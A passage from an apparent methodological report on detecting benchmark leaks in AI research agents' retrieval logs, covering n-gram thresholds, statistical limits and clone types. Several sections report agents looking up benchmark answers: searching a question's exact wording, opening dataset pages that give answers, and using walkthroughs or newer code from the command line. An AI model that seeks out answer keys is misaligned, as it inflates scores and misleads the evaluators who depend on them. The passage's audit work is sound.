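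Developers of plagiarism detectors also have to choose a minimum match length. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes a method for finding copied passages that ignores every match below a "noise threshold". It recommends the lowest threshold that eliminates coincidental matches, because raising it further makes the method worse at finding copied text that has been rearranged. By this standard, an evaluator should choose the length by testing it on the kind of text being checked. *Agent2World* does not report such a test.

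### Evidence from training data

Singh and colleagues compared different lengths most directly. They searched the training data of seven models for leaked items from 13 benchmarks, using minimum runs of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens. They could not tell for certain which items had helped a model, so they relied on its scores. For each length, they removed the flagged items and measured how far the model's score on the rest fell below its score on the whole benchmark. If a longer minimum run failed to flag some items on which the model did unusually well, they concluded that it had missed real leaks.

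By this standard, lengths above eight missed leaks on nearly all the benchmarks. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, 67.9% of the items had at least one match at n = 8 for the largest Llama 1 model, but only 33.8% did at n = 10. The model also did better on the items that matched at n = 8 but not at n = 10. Singh and colleagues think the GPT-3 and PaLM teams probably used rules that were too strict, which may explain why those teams saw little effect from contamination.

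These results suggest that ten may be too long, but they do not apply directly to search logs because the researchers counted the models' own tokens, which are often pieces of words. For code, ten whitespace tokens may be closer in length to the 20 model tokens they tested than to the 8 or 10. That would make misses more likely in *Agent2World* than if it counted ten model tokens.

Short matches may matter more in training than in search. PIQA evaluators compare the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, and Singh and colleagues suggest that even unrelated fragments in the training data could make the correct wording more probable. An agent searching the web, by contrast, gains very little from reading eight tokens of a 600-line program.

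The evidence is also correlational, so a rule that happened to flag easy questions would appear to have found leaks. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the models' answers makes single cases hard to judge too. One arithmetic question asks about wheels for 57 cars and 73 motorcycles, and the closest match in the training data was the phrase "cars and 73 motorcycles". Only the two larger of the four Llama 1 models answered correctly. Singh and colleagues doubt that this match was a false alarm. They tested nothing shorter than eight tokens, so their results do not show that eight is the best length.

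Jiang and colleagues found evidence that n-gram rules can also flag too much text. They used such rules to remove supposedly contaminated documents from a training set, then trained small GPT-2 models on the rest. In some runs they removed more than 30% of the tokens, and the model performed about as well as before. They concluded that many of the removed documents were not contaminated. In separate experiments, adding test items with their answers to the training data usually raised scores, so the models could benefit from leaks.

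### A shorter run for search logs

Accidental matches increase in proportion to the amount of text searched. Llama 2's training data contained 2 trillion tokens, 100 million times as many as the 20,000-token log in the example. If c is 0.05, shortening the run by one token multiplies the expected accidental matches by 20, so a run about six tokens shorter in the log gives the same expected number as the longer run in the training data. If c is 0.01, the difference is four tokens. A 13-token minimum for the training data is therefore equivalent to a minimum of seven to nine tokens for the log.

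False alarms also do less harm in this kind of audit, because an evaluator with 151 tasks can read every match and dismiss the licences and import lines in an afternoon. A filter for training data deletes text automatically, and it removes too many passages for anyone to read them all.

For the two Python benchmarks in *Agent2World*, these considerations favour a minimum of about eight tokens. The case is weaker for Text2World, because PDDL boilerplate such as the nine-token action opening would cause more false alarms. Even there, an eight-token minimum would have caught the watering example with the extra space. *Agent2World* gives results only for ten tokens and does not report the longest run that each log shared with its reference solution, as *Latxa* does for its test items. A zero in its results could therefore mean that a log came within one token of a match or that it shared only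 a few common symbols with the solution.

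## If retrieved text matches a reference solution, what has been shown?

If the ten-token check in *Agent2World* had flagged a task, the researchers would still have had to interpret the match. A match alone supports only the weakest of the four conclusions an evaluator might want to draw from it.

| Conclusion | What it needs beyond the match |
|---|---|
| Overlap: the two texts share a sequence | Nothing, unless the sequence spans two pages that the evaluator joined together |
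| Exposure: the page reveals the solution or part of it | A person or program has to judge whether the shared text gives away anything the agent was supposed to work out |
| Use: the agent relied on the page | Signs of it in the agent's reasoning or finished work, or a repeat of the run without the page |
| Effect: the score rose because of the page | An estimate of how the agent would have scored without the page |

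The invented forum reply about the plant-watering robot shares ten tokens with the reference solution, so there is overlap. There is also some exposure, because the shared tokens state when the robot can water a plant. The reply leaves out that a watered plant is no longer dry, and an agent that copied it would probably copy the omission too. An evaluator could look for this mistake in the agent's finished program to find out whether the agent used the reply. A shared mistake is better evidence of copying than shared correct code, because programmers working separately often write the same correct line but rarely make the same mistake.

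An agent that copied this mistake would also produce a worse program, one that lets the robot water the same plant repeatedly. It would have used the leak and perhaps lost marks as a result. If the agent wrote the correct version, the reply may have contributed nothing, because a task description would normally say that the robot needs water and has to be at the plant.

### Innocent matches

Like import lines and licence headers, templates that a software library requires can match even when a page has nothing to do with the task. Environments written for recent versions of Gymnasium, for example, usually contain a method that begins like this:

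```python
def reset(self, *, seed: int | None = None, options: dict | None = None):
```

This line has 15 tokens when split at whitespace, so any two programs that contain it share six runs of ten tokens, even if one simulates a chess game and the other a robot arm.

The task prompt can also cause innocent matches. In *Agent2World*, the prompt for the grid game CliffWalking begins "Cliff walking involves crossing a gridworld from start to goal", which is exactly ten tokens. Gymnasium's public documentation for the game opens with the same words. If the reference program included this description as a comment, the documentation page would match it, even though the agent already had that text in its prompt. The Deep Researcher named the official documentation as a basis for its report on CliffWalking, so it probably opened such a page. Since the check flagged nothing, the reference program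 presumably doesn't contain the description.

A page may also match a benchmark because both drew on the same source. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports such matches from a search of GPT-3's training data for test items. The search flagged more than 90% of the examples in three reading-comprehension benchmarks (QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP). In every match the team inspected, the training data contained the passage that the question was about, but not the question or its answer. The search also flagged a quarter of a German-English translation test. None of those matches paired a sentence with its translation, and most were snippets of news in one language.

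If retrieved text matches a reference solution because both come from a common source, the match is harmless only if that source lacks the answer. Text2World, for example, was built from public PDDL files, so a page containing one of them would reveal the solution even if the page's author had never heard of the benchmark.

### Removing shared text before the comparison

An evaluator can prevent many innocent matches by removing known shared text from the reference solution's runs before searching the log for them. Let P be the task prompt and C a collection of ten-token runs that occur in many unrelated documents. The runs that remain are

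S′(G) = S(G) \ (S(P) ∪ C),

where the backslash means "without". The task then counts as contaminated only if S′(G) ∩ S(L) ≠ ∅. In the CliffWalking example, the opening sentence would no longer cause a match, but a page with the complete program would still match through its code.

*MixtureVitae* (2025), a paper on a training dataset, describes a similar procedure. The dataset's developers used a list of text patterns to filter boilerplate, exam instructions and formatting out of the benchmarks. They also removed every 13-gram that occurred in a benchmark's training split, the part released for training, leaving only 13-grams unique to the test questions. In an audit of an agent, the closest equivalent to the training split is whatever the evaluator gave the agent, such as the prompt and any worked examples.

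The collection C requires a definition of "common". Under the GPT-3 team's cut-off of ten documents, a leaked solution would count as common once twenty websites had copied it, and the filter would delete the evidence of the leak. *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (Citron and Ginsparg, 2014) addresses this problem in a search for copied text in scientific articles. Authors often recycle their own sentences, so a phrase may occur in many articles and still come from one research group. Citron and Ginsparg therefore counted a 7-gram as common only if it occurred in articles by at least four groups of authors with no co-authors linking them. "The rest of this article is organized" would easily qualify. An evaluator of agents could apply the same principle by counting how many unrelated subjects a phrase occurs in, instead of how many pages, so that twenty copies of one solution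 count once.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, gives common n-grams less weight instead of removing them. It uses inverse document frequency, which in its basic form gives an n-gram the weight log(N/d) if it occurs in d out of N documents. Out of 1,000 pages, an n-gram that occurs on 500 has a weight of 0.7, and one that occurs on a single page has a weight of 6.9. The developers add up the weights of all matching n-grams, so a few rare matches count for more than a long stretch of boilerplate. However, the evaluator has to decide how high the total must be before a task counts as contaminated.

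Any such filter can hide relevant matches. For example, an evaluator who removed the code that the ByteSized32 games share could miss that an agent working on one game had found the code of another. In an audit of 151 tasks, it would be safer to keep such matches on the list and label them as probably innocent.

### Did the agent use the page?

An agent that retrieves a page with the complete answer may not have used it. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes excerpts from agents' runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In one run, the agent guessed that its question came from a benchmark and searched for the exact wording. It had already found the answer in independent sources when this search returned a dataset record with the same answer. A log check would show that the agent retrieved the record and then answered correctly,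 which looks like copying.

Another agent opened a dataset entry on Hugging Face because, according to its written reasoning, the entry might contain the answer. It then noted that the entry "directly gives the answer". This is about as clear as evidence in a transcript gets that an agent used a leaked answer. In a third run, the agent found a GitHub discussion about a misspelt name in the benchmark's answer key and repeated the corrected spelling in its reasoning, apparently adopting it as the answer. The judge still marked its final answer wrong, for reasons not given in the excerpt.

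Transcripts are most useful when the agent comments on a page, but it may not. An evaluator can test more directly whether the agent used a page by removing the page and running the agent again. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) did this on a large scale with a small language model that answered HotpotQA questions by searching Wikipedia. They deleted one retrieved document at a time, kept everything before that point the same, and let the agent continue. They then compared the new run with the original on the quality of the final answer and the next search, and on the number of steps.

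They also gave each document, along with the question, to a separate model to see whether the document helped it answer. It helped in only 770 of 23,322 cases. In 508 of those, about two thirds, deleting the document left the agent no worse off overall. For example, one question asked for the party of a governor of Hawaii. The agent had learned her party from an early search, so a later passage about it made no difference.

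However, a single repeat is weak evidence. On average, the agent's answers were slightly better after a deletion, which suggests that many of the differences arose because the second run happened to take a different path. To test whether an agent relied on a leaked page, an evaluator would need to repeat the run several times with the page and several times without it.

### How often agents find leaked answers

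Han and colleagues found that three Perplexity search agents retrieved a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and about 1% in SimpleQA. The researchers ran GPQA four times, and the agents retrieved a copy in 1.9% to 4.2% of all attempts at its questions, depending on the agent. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

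The researchers got these rates by checking web addresses, not by matching text. For Humanity's Last Exam, they looked for "hle" in Hugging Face addresses, so an address containing "athlete" would also have counted. The rates therefore measure how often agents retrieved a suspicious address on one site, not how often they saw an answer.

Wang and colleagues looked at what the pages contained. They tested an open agent called Tongyi Deep Research on 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks and distinguished three kinds of leak:

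- Benchmark metadata leakage: a search returns an address that suggests a benchmark or an exam site.
- Question-context leakage: a page contains the question, or the passage it came from, without the answer.
- Explicit answer leakage: a page contains both the question and its correct answer.

A language model identified explicit answers, and its labels mostly matched those of human reviewers. The table shows how often such answers appeared and how the agent's provisional answers changed from one step to the next. The hazard ratio in the last column is the agent's chance of reaching a correct answer in any given step after a leak, divided by its chance if there had been no leak. A ratio of 2 means the chance doubled.

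| Benchmark | Questions | Questions with an explicit answer leak | Correct before the leak | Correct one step later | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24%) | 19% | 79% | 2.3 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (8%) | 18% | 82% | 2.2 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3%) | 0% | 80% | 2.2 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (3%) | 8% | 90% | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2%) | 20% | 100% | 8.9 |
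| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (1%) | 8% | 48% | 2.5 |

The agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions, and this benchmark accounts for more than four fifths of all questions with explicit leaks. The high hazard ratio for Humanity's Last Exam is based on only three questions and has a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 32. For Medbullets, the interval just includes 1, the value that corresponds to no effect.

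The jumps in accuracy are strong evidence that the agent used the leaked answers, but they overstate how much it gained. The researchers counted a step as incorrect if the agent had not yet given a provisional answer. Some of the increase therefore comes from the agent giving an answer at all, and it might have given the correct one a few steps later without the leak.

Pages with the question but not the answer had a hazard ratio of 0.64 on MedQA and 0.72 on MedMCQA, so the agent was slower to reach a correct answer after finding such a page. The effect was not statistically significant on the other four benchmarks. On MedMCQA, the agent found the question without the answer in 115 cases and answered 62% of them correctly, compared with 87% of all questions. The agent may have searched longer on hard questions and so found more copies of them. This is more plausible than a copy of the question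 confusing the agent enough to lower its accuracy that much.

Suspicious addresses were even less informative. They appeared for about three quarters of the MedMCQA questions, partly because the list of suspicious terms included ordinary words like "test" and "question". Their hazard ratio was below 1 on five of the six benchmarks.

Exposure can also be common and have almost no effect on a score. When Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 MedQA questions, it visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. It answered 99% correctly with web search and 97% without. The leaks probably raised the score by a few points at most, because the model could answer nearly all the questions without searching.

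### How much leaks raise scores

The effect of leaks on a benchmark score depends on how many questions they affect and how much they help on those questions:

change in score = r × (a₁ − a₀)

Here r is the share of questions affected by leaks, a₁ is the agent's accuracy on them with the leaks, and a₀ is its accuracy on them without the leaks. An evaluator can measure r and a₁ from the original test but has to estimate a₀.

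The easiest way to estimate a₀ is to use the agent's accuracy on the unaffected questions. Han and colleagues made this comparison on Humanity's Last Exam, and it suggested that leaks raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for one agent and about 20 for another. On SimpleQA, two of the three agents correctly answered every question for which they had found a copy of the benchmark, about 7 points above their accuracy on the rest. But on GPQA, the agents did no better on the affected questions than on the others, and sometimes did worse.

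This comparison assumes that the affected and unaffected questions are equally difficult. To avoid that assumption, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the agents on the questions where they had found leaks. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. On GPQA, Sonar Deep Research, the most thorough of the three agents, also did worse on its affected questions once the site was blocked. The leaks had apparently helped it with harder-than-average questions, which hid the benefit in the first comparison. Leaks could have had only a small effect on GPQA scores anyway, since the scores hardly changed even when the researchers turned off web search.

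If the 15% drop means 15 percentage points, leaks on 3.4% of the questions raised the total score on Humanity's Last Exam by about half a point. The true effect could be larger, because an agent that cannot open Hugging Face may find the same answer elsewhere, or smaller, because the block also removed legitimate material.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge assuming that questions with and without signs of a leak were equally difficult. They report that leaks inflated performance by up to 4% on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure appears to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 with no sign of a leak (20.8%). But the agent found an explicit answer to only three questions, which could have raised the score by at most 2 points. The same calculation for MedMCQA implies that leaks lowered the score by 3 points, although explicit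 answers were most common there. The questions with suspicious addresses were probably harder than the rest on MedMCQA and easier on Humanity's Last Exam.

The GPT-3 team's check flagged 29% of PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, and the model scored 3 points lower on the remaining questions. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the team suspected that the questions PIQA's writers had copied from websites were easier, though they could not prove it. This result weakens Singh and colleagues' case for shorter n-grams, because they treated unusually high scores on flagged PIQA questions as a sign of real leaks.

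Pang and colleagues report enough figures to compare both methods on the same data. They ran five agents on BrowseComp, identified the runs with leaks, and then remeasured accuracy on those questions with benchmark pages and answer files blocked. The last column below, calculated from their overall scores, shows what an evaluator would have concluded by comparing affected with unaffected questions.

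| Agent | Questions affected | Accuracy on them with leaks | Accuracy on them with leaks blocked | Benefit found by blocking | Benefit found by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 25.9 points | 6.6 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 4.8 points | 17.4 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 11.5 points | 17.5 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 26.9 points | 22.6 points |
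| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 45.1 points | 31.8 points |

The comparison underestimates the benefit for three agents and overestimates it for two, so no simple correction would fix it. Blocking also gives uncertain results when few questions are affected. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, about 27 questions were affected (2.1% of BrowseComp), and the number answered correctly fell from 21 to 14. Agents often give different answers when they repeat a task, so some of that drop may be chance.

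With the leaks blocked, Apodex-mini still answered about three quarters of the affected questions correctly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar case. The company flagged 11 BrowseComp problems that the model had solved in an unintended way. When it ran them again with the leaks removed, the model still answered 8 correctly. Marking all 11 as wrong would have penalised the model for eight problems that it could solve without the leaks. However, it may still have used the leaks to solve those eight the first time.

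*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) studied leaks in training data and avoided unequal difficulty by scoring every task both with and without exposure. Each programming task had four options, and the right choice depended on a private fact that the model could not work out. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving one the facts for half the tasks and the other the facts for the rest. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The models still got most of the tasks wrong, although they had seen each training record 32 times. The exact size of the effect depends on how Singh trained and combined the models, but the result shows that most answers can stay the same even when exposure is certain. A leak found during a search can affect the answer more directly, because the agent has the page available when it decides.

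A higher score does not necessarily change a system's ranking. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested 47 public models on original and paraphrased versions of the same questions. A model that had memorised the original wording should do worse on the paraphrase. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Xiao and Cheng conclude that leaks in training data had helped most of these models by similar amounts.

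That is less likely for leaks found during a search, because each agent has its own search tools and habits. In the BrowseComp experiment, blocking the leaks lowered Apodex-mini's overall score by only 0.1 points but lowered Agents-A1's by 5.1 points, from 63.4% to 58.3%. Agents-A1 dropped below Pang and colleagues' own smaller model, which scored 61.6%. They had an interest in that outcome and gave no leak rate for their model, but the size of the drop follows directly from the figures in the table.

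## What does a result of zero matches show?

When a check finds a match, the evaluator can read the matching passage, but zero matches leave nothing to inspect. Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. In an audit of retrieval logs, thoroughness depends on the share of leaks the check flags (its sensitivity) and on whether the log contains everything the agent read.

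### The number of tasks

Let r be the share of tasks on which an agent retrieves a detectable leak, meaning one that the check would flag. If the tasks are independent of one another, the probability that N tasks produce no match is (1 − r)^N. The usual upper limit for r is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^N = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

For the 151 tasks in *Agent2World*, the upper limit on the true match rate is 2.0%. If the true rate were higher, an audit of this size would find at least one match more than 95% of the time. The "rule of three", a common approximation for samples above 30, puts the limit at 3/N, which also gives 2.0%.

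| Benchmark | Tasks without a match | Upper limit for detectable leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Text2World | 101 | 2.9% |
| ByteSized32 | 32 | 8.9% |
| Code World Models Benchmark | 18 | 15.3% |
| All three | 151 | 2.0% |

Both the Code World Models Benchmark and Text2World had zero matches, but the upper limit on the leak rate is about five times as high for the Code World Models Benchmark. The combined limit of 2.0% doesn't show this difference because it is calculated as if leaks were equally common on all three benchmarks, although two thirds of the tasks are PDDL models and the rest are Python programs. For the 50 Python tasks alone, the limit is 5.8%.

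The researchers checked all 151 logs, so they know that none shares a ten-token run with its reference solution. These limits apply to repeat runs of the tasks or to new tasks of the same kind, not to those logs. Search results change over time, so the agent could find pages in a second run that it missed in the first.

The limit comes from a procedure that gives a correct limit in at least 95% of repeated audits, if the evaluator fixes the number of items in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the same formula for false alarms in detectors of AI-written text and warns that the limit is not a probability that the true rate is low. The paper also calculates that an audit needs 2,995 items with no events to bring the limit below 0.1%.

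Leaks can be rare enough that an audit finds none by chance. CAISI found that o3 had looked up newer code to solve two of 498 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rate of 0.4%. If leaks were that common in *Agent2World*, even a perfect check of 151 tasks would find nothing 54% of the time.

### Related tasks

The formula treats each task as independent evidence, but tasks in a benchmark are often related. The games in ByteSized32 share basic classes and come from one repository, so an agent that found a copy of that repository could get many solutions at once. If the agent could not reach a copy, all 32 logs would be clean for the same reason.

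Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a similar problem in safety tests whose prompts come from a small number of templates. The strength of the relationship is the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if the tasks in a group are independent and 1 if they always have the same outcome. In groups of m tasks, N tasks contain roughly as much information as

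N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. If the 32 games form one group and ρ is 0.1, they are worth about eight independent tasks.

Kaur cautions that putting this reduced number into the upper-limit formula gives only a rough approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the underlying rate varies between groups. If each benchmark is one group and ρ = 0.1, this model raises the upper limit for ByteSized32 from 8.9% to about 20%, and for the Code World Models Benchmark from 15.3% to about 27%. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, but any positive correlation makes a result of zero matches more likely at a given leak rate, and therefore weaker as evidence.

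### Leaks that the check misses

So far, r has covered only detectable leaks. If the check flags a share s of all leaks, the limit for leaks of every kind is

[1 − 0.05^(1/N)] / s.

Epidemiologists make the same correction for infections. *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, the protocol for a study of COVID-19 in England, planned 476 swab tests in each local area. The researchers assumed that the test would detect 65% of infections, slightly fewer than in a clinic, because people would take their own swabs. If all the tests in an area were negative, they could rule out an infection rate above 1.2% there. With a perfect test, they could have ruled out any rate above about 0.8%.

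*Agent2World* reports no sensitivity for its check. The next table shows how strongly the limits depend on it, again assuming independent tasks.

| Benchmark | All leaks flagged | Half flagged | One in five flagged | One in ten flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text2World | 2.9% | 5.8% | 14.6% | 29.2% |
| ByteSized32 | 8.9% | 17.9% | 44.7% | 89.4% |
| Code World Models Benchmark | 15.3% | 30.7% | 76.7% | No limit |
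| All three | 2.0% | 3.9% | 9.8% | 19.6% |

At a sensitivity of one in ten, the formula gives an upper limit above 100% for the Code World Models Benchmark, so zero matches would rule out nothing. Sensitivity could be that low if most leaks are heavily edited. In the earlier calculation for random edits, the ten-token check caught only 13% of copies that kept half the original tokens.

Sensitivity also matters for the runs the researchers have already checked. If K of the tasks leaked and the check had an independent chance s of flagging each one, it would miss all of them with probability (1 − s)^K. At s = 0.5, this probability is 6% for four leaked tasks and 3% for five, so zero matches cannot rule out four at the 95% level. At s = 0.2, zero matches cannot rule out 13 leaked tasks. These figures do not depend on how many tasks the researchers checked.

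Four leaks among the 101 Text2World tasks would hardly change the average score. But on the Code World Models Benchmark, four leaks could account for the entire benefit of searching on the six environments with discrete actions. Nothing in *Agent2World* suggests that this happened, but zero matches alone can't rule it out unless the check catches well over half of all leaks.

An evaluator has to measure sensitivity on known leaks, for example by planting copies in the logs. Kaur calls such a test a positive control and argues that no one can judge how strong a null result is without it. The measured sensitivity can still be uncertain if there are few known leaks. Wang and colleagues checked their language-model detector against human labels for the first 160 questions of the medical benchmark Medbullets and found that it had caught 83.3% of the answer leaks. The detector flagged only ten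 search steps on the whole benchmark and made no false alarms in the labelled part, so it must have caught either five of six leaks or ten of twelve. The figure also doesn't measure the sensitivity of the ten-token check, which works differently and was run on other material.

### Choosing a leak rate in advance

Veterinary authorities face a similar question when they want to declare a region free of a cattle disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain the usual method in a review. The authorities choose a low infection rate, called the design prevalence, and calculate how likely their tests would be to find at least one case if the disease were present at that rate.

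For an audit of logs, the probability of finding at least one leak is 1 − (1 − rs)^N, where r is now the chosen rate for all leaks. Suppose an evaluator would worry about leaks on 5% of tasks (r = 0.05) and the check catches half of them (s = 0.5). The check would then have a 92% chance of flagging at least one of the 101 Text2World tasks, but only a 56% chance on ByteSized32 and 37% on the Code World Models Benchmark. On the Code World Models Benchmark, the check would probably find nothing even if the leaks were there.

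An evaluator might start out thinking that a leak rate of 5% and a rate of zero are equally likely. Given the same numbers, finding zero matches on Text2World would lower the probability of the 5% rate from 50% to 7%, while finding zero on the Code World Models Benchmark would lower it only to 39%. Someone who started with stronger suspicions would end up with higher figures in both cases.

Meletis and colleagues note that simple versions of this method assume that all animals are equally likely to be infected and equally likely to be tested. The first assumption is doubtful for benchmarks too, because many tutorials reimplement CartPole, whereas an obscure planning model may exist in a single repository. An audit could therefore concentrate on the tasks with the most public solutions, just as veterinary authorities can test high-risk farms more often.

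### What a log can lack

Text comparison cannot find a leak that is missing from the log. A result of zero matches also does not show that the log is complete, since an empty file or a file full of error messages would give the same result.

Truncation is one possible cause of a zero-match result. Many tools shorten long web pages, so they might cut off part of a page that contains a whole ByteSized32 game. If the tool cuts the page before the agent sees it, the log still records what the agent read. If the agent receives the full page but the log keeps only the beginning, the check could miss a solution that the agent saw.

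Some research agents use a second model to summarize each page and then store the summary. A summary can state every rule of an environment without repeating ten consecutive tokens of its code, so the evaluator also needs the original page text. A log with only the original pages is not enough either, because it may contain text that never reached the agent's main model.

Converting a PDF to text can insert page numbers into a program, join neighbouring words or split a long line, and any of these can break a ten-token run. An image of code produces no text unless the logging software can read it, but a model that accepts images may still be able to read the code. The log in *Agent2World* contains "all textual contents" that the Deep Researcher retrieved, which would not include images.

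Outsiders who audit commercial agents don't have a full log to search. Wang and colleagues instead matched the questions against the content of the pages each agent listed, then confirmed the leaked answers by hand. But a page may have changed since the agent visited it, and the list would not include search snippets from pages the agent never opened.

*Agent2World* also leaves some doubt about which runs its check covered. The researchers tested their system with two language models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8b, but the counts of 32, 18 and 101 correspond to one run per task. They may have checked only one model's logs or combined the two. They also tested a simpler version in which a single agent searched the web and ran code. The check covers only the Deep Researcher's logs, so it would not apply to that version's scores.

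### Leaks outside the search tool

Agents can get solutions without using a search tool, as CAISI's cases show. On the 40 tasks of the hacking benchmark Cybench, CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 succeeded with the help of an online walkthrough or flag, and one in which o3 did. In these cases, and in o3's two code lookups on SWE-bench Verified, the agents used the command line, Python code or a package installer.

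None of the six instances would have appeared in a log of web searches. CAISI found them by using a tool based on language models to search complete transcripts, which record every command and its output. Human reviewers confirmed each one. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed others, and it counted only successful attempts, so agents may have seen solutions more often than it reported.

The results also varied by model. On Cybench, CAISI found no such solutions by older or less capable models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Claude. On SWE-bench Verified, it found them for o3 but not for GPT-5. A clean audit of one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even with the same tools and tasks.

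Package installers are difficult to police because agents often need them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that installing software was the most common reason agents used the internet. CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline, and for cybersecurity tasks it allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites.

The same route could matter for *Agent2World*, because anyone can install Gymnasium, the source of the Code World Models Benchmark, with Python's package installer. If the Model Developer's sandbox already included the library or allowed the agent to install it, the agent could read closely related code without visiting a web page.

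Evaluators can also leave answers inside the test environment. According to NIST's *Background*, an introduction to CAISI's findings, the evaluation organisation METR saw models obtain an existing implementation or the answer that the scoring software used to check their work. Only a record of the agent's file access and commands could reveal this.

### How a denylist affects the meaning of zero

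A denylist and an exact check both work best against verbatim copies on well-known sites. If an evaluator uses both, the denylist removes many of the leaks that the check would most easily catch. The remaining leaks may more often be edited versions, which the check tends to miss. This is an inference from how the two methods work, and *Agent2World* contains no measurement to confirm it.

Suppose, for example, that an agent without a denylist would find leaked solutions on 20 tasks. Fifteen are exact copies in the original repositories, two are exact copies elsewhere, and three are rewritten versions with no shared ten-token run. The check would flag 17 of the 20, a sensitivity of 85%. If a denylist blocks the original repositories and the agent doesn't find replacements, five leaks remain. The check would flag two of them, so its sensitivity falls to 40%.

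The denylist has still reduced the number of leaked tasks by 15. But an evaluator who measured the check's sensitivity without the denylist and then divided by 85% would get a limit less than half the correct one. The evaluator has to measure sensitivity on the kinds of leak that can still get past the denylist.

A result of zero matches can still be informative when the evaluator has blocked the original address. Developers copy public code to their own accounts, and websites mirror popular repositories, so the evaluator is unlikely to know every copy. Because an unedited copy would still produce a match, zero matches would be evidence that the agent did not find one.

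The reply is strongest for Text2World. When Hu and colleagues assembled it, they removed PDDL files that were more than 90% similar to others on a vocabulary-based measure. Those near-copies may still be online. If the denylist left out the original repositories and competition archives, as its published examples suggest, the agent could also have opened exact copies, and 101 logs with no matches are fairly good evidence that it did not read them.

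For the Code World Models Benchmark, the denylist covered the two most obvious sources of exact copies, the benchmark's own code and the OpenAI Gym repository. Many of the remaining sources are probably tutorials, which tend to use different variable names, shorter code and fewer features. For these reasons, and because the benchmark has only 18 tasks, its result of zero matches is much weaker evidence than Text2World's.

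### What the model already knows

Even a perfect check of a complete log would not show whether the model had already memorized the answers. Hu and colleagues found a low contamination rate for Text2World, but they tested GPT-4 and not the two models used in *Agent2World*, so their finding does not establish whether those models had memorized answers. They also caution that contamination is hard to eliminate completely because PDDL is so widely used.

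Memory alone is a poor explanation for the benefit of searching, since the same language model wrote the programs with and without the Deep Researcher. But a retrieved page might mention an environment's name or an unusual constant, which could prompt the model to recall code that it would not have produced from the task description. The log would contain no part of the solution beyond that cue, so the check would correctly report no match.

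## Which leaks share no ten-token sequence with the reference solution?

A retrieved page can contain a complete solution and still share no ten-token run with the reference. Blocks World, a standard planning problem about a robot hand that stacks blocks, includes this PDDL action:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (not (ontable ?x)) (not (clear ?x))
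               (not (handempty)) (holding ?x)))
```

The hand can pick up a block if nothing is on top of the block, the block is on the table and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand is holding the block, and those three conditions are no longer true.

Splitting the action at whitespace gives 23 tokens, which form 14 overlapping runs of ten. Suppose a lecturer posts the same action on a course website but writes `?b`, for "block", instead of `?x`. PDDL software treats the two versions as identical, because variable names have no meaning. But six of the 23 tokens contain the variable, and the longest stretch without it is five tokens: `(handempty)) :effect (and (not (ontable`. Every run of ten therefore includes the renamed variable, and the check finds no match.

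Spacing can have the same effect, as in the watering example. Some programmers leave a space inside every bracket and write `( clear ?x )`. In that style the action has 51 tokens, and the longest run it shares with the original is `pick-up :parameters`. Adding just two spaces, one after `?x` in the condition `(ontable ?x)` and one after the bracket in the last `(not`, also leaves no shared run longer than nine tokens.

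### From reformatting to prose

Software engineers call copied code a clone and usually distinguish four types. Type 1 clones differ from the original only in layout and comments. Type 2 clones also have different names or values. Type 3 clones have whole statements added, removed or changed. Type 4 clones do the same job with different code. The table shows the pick-up action after increasingly deep changes.

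| Change to the pick-up action | Longest run shared with the original | Clone type |
|---|---|---|
| Different line breaks and indentation | 23 tokens | 1 |
| Spaces inside all brackets | 2 tokens | 1 |
| `?x` renamed to `?b` | 5 tokens | 2 |
| Names translated into Spanish | 4 tokens | 2 |
| Conditions and effects listed in reverse order | 6 tokens | 3 or 4 |
| Rewritten as a Python function | None | 4 |
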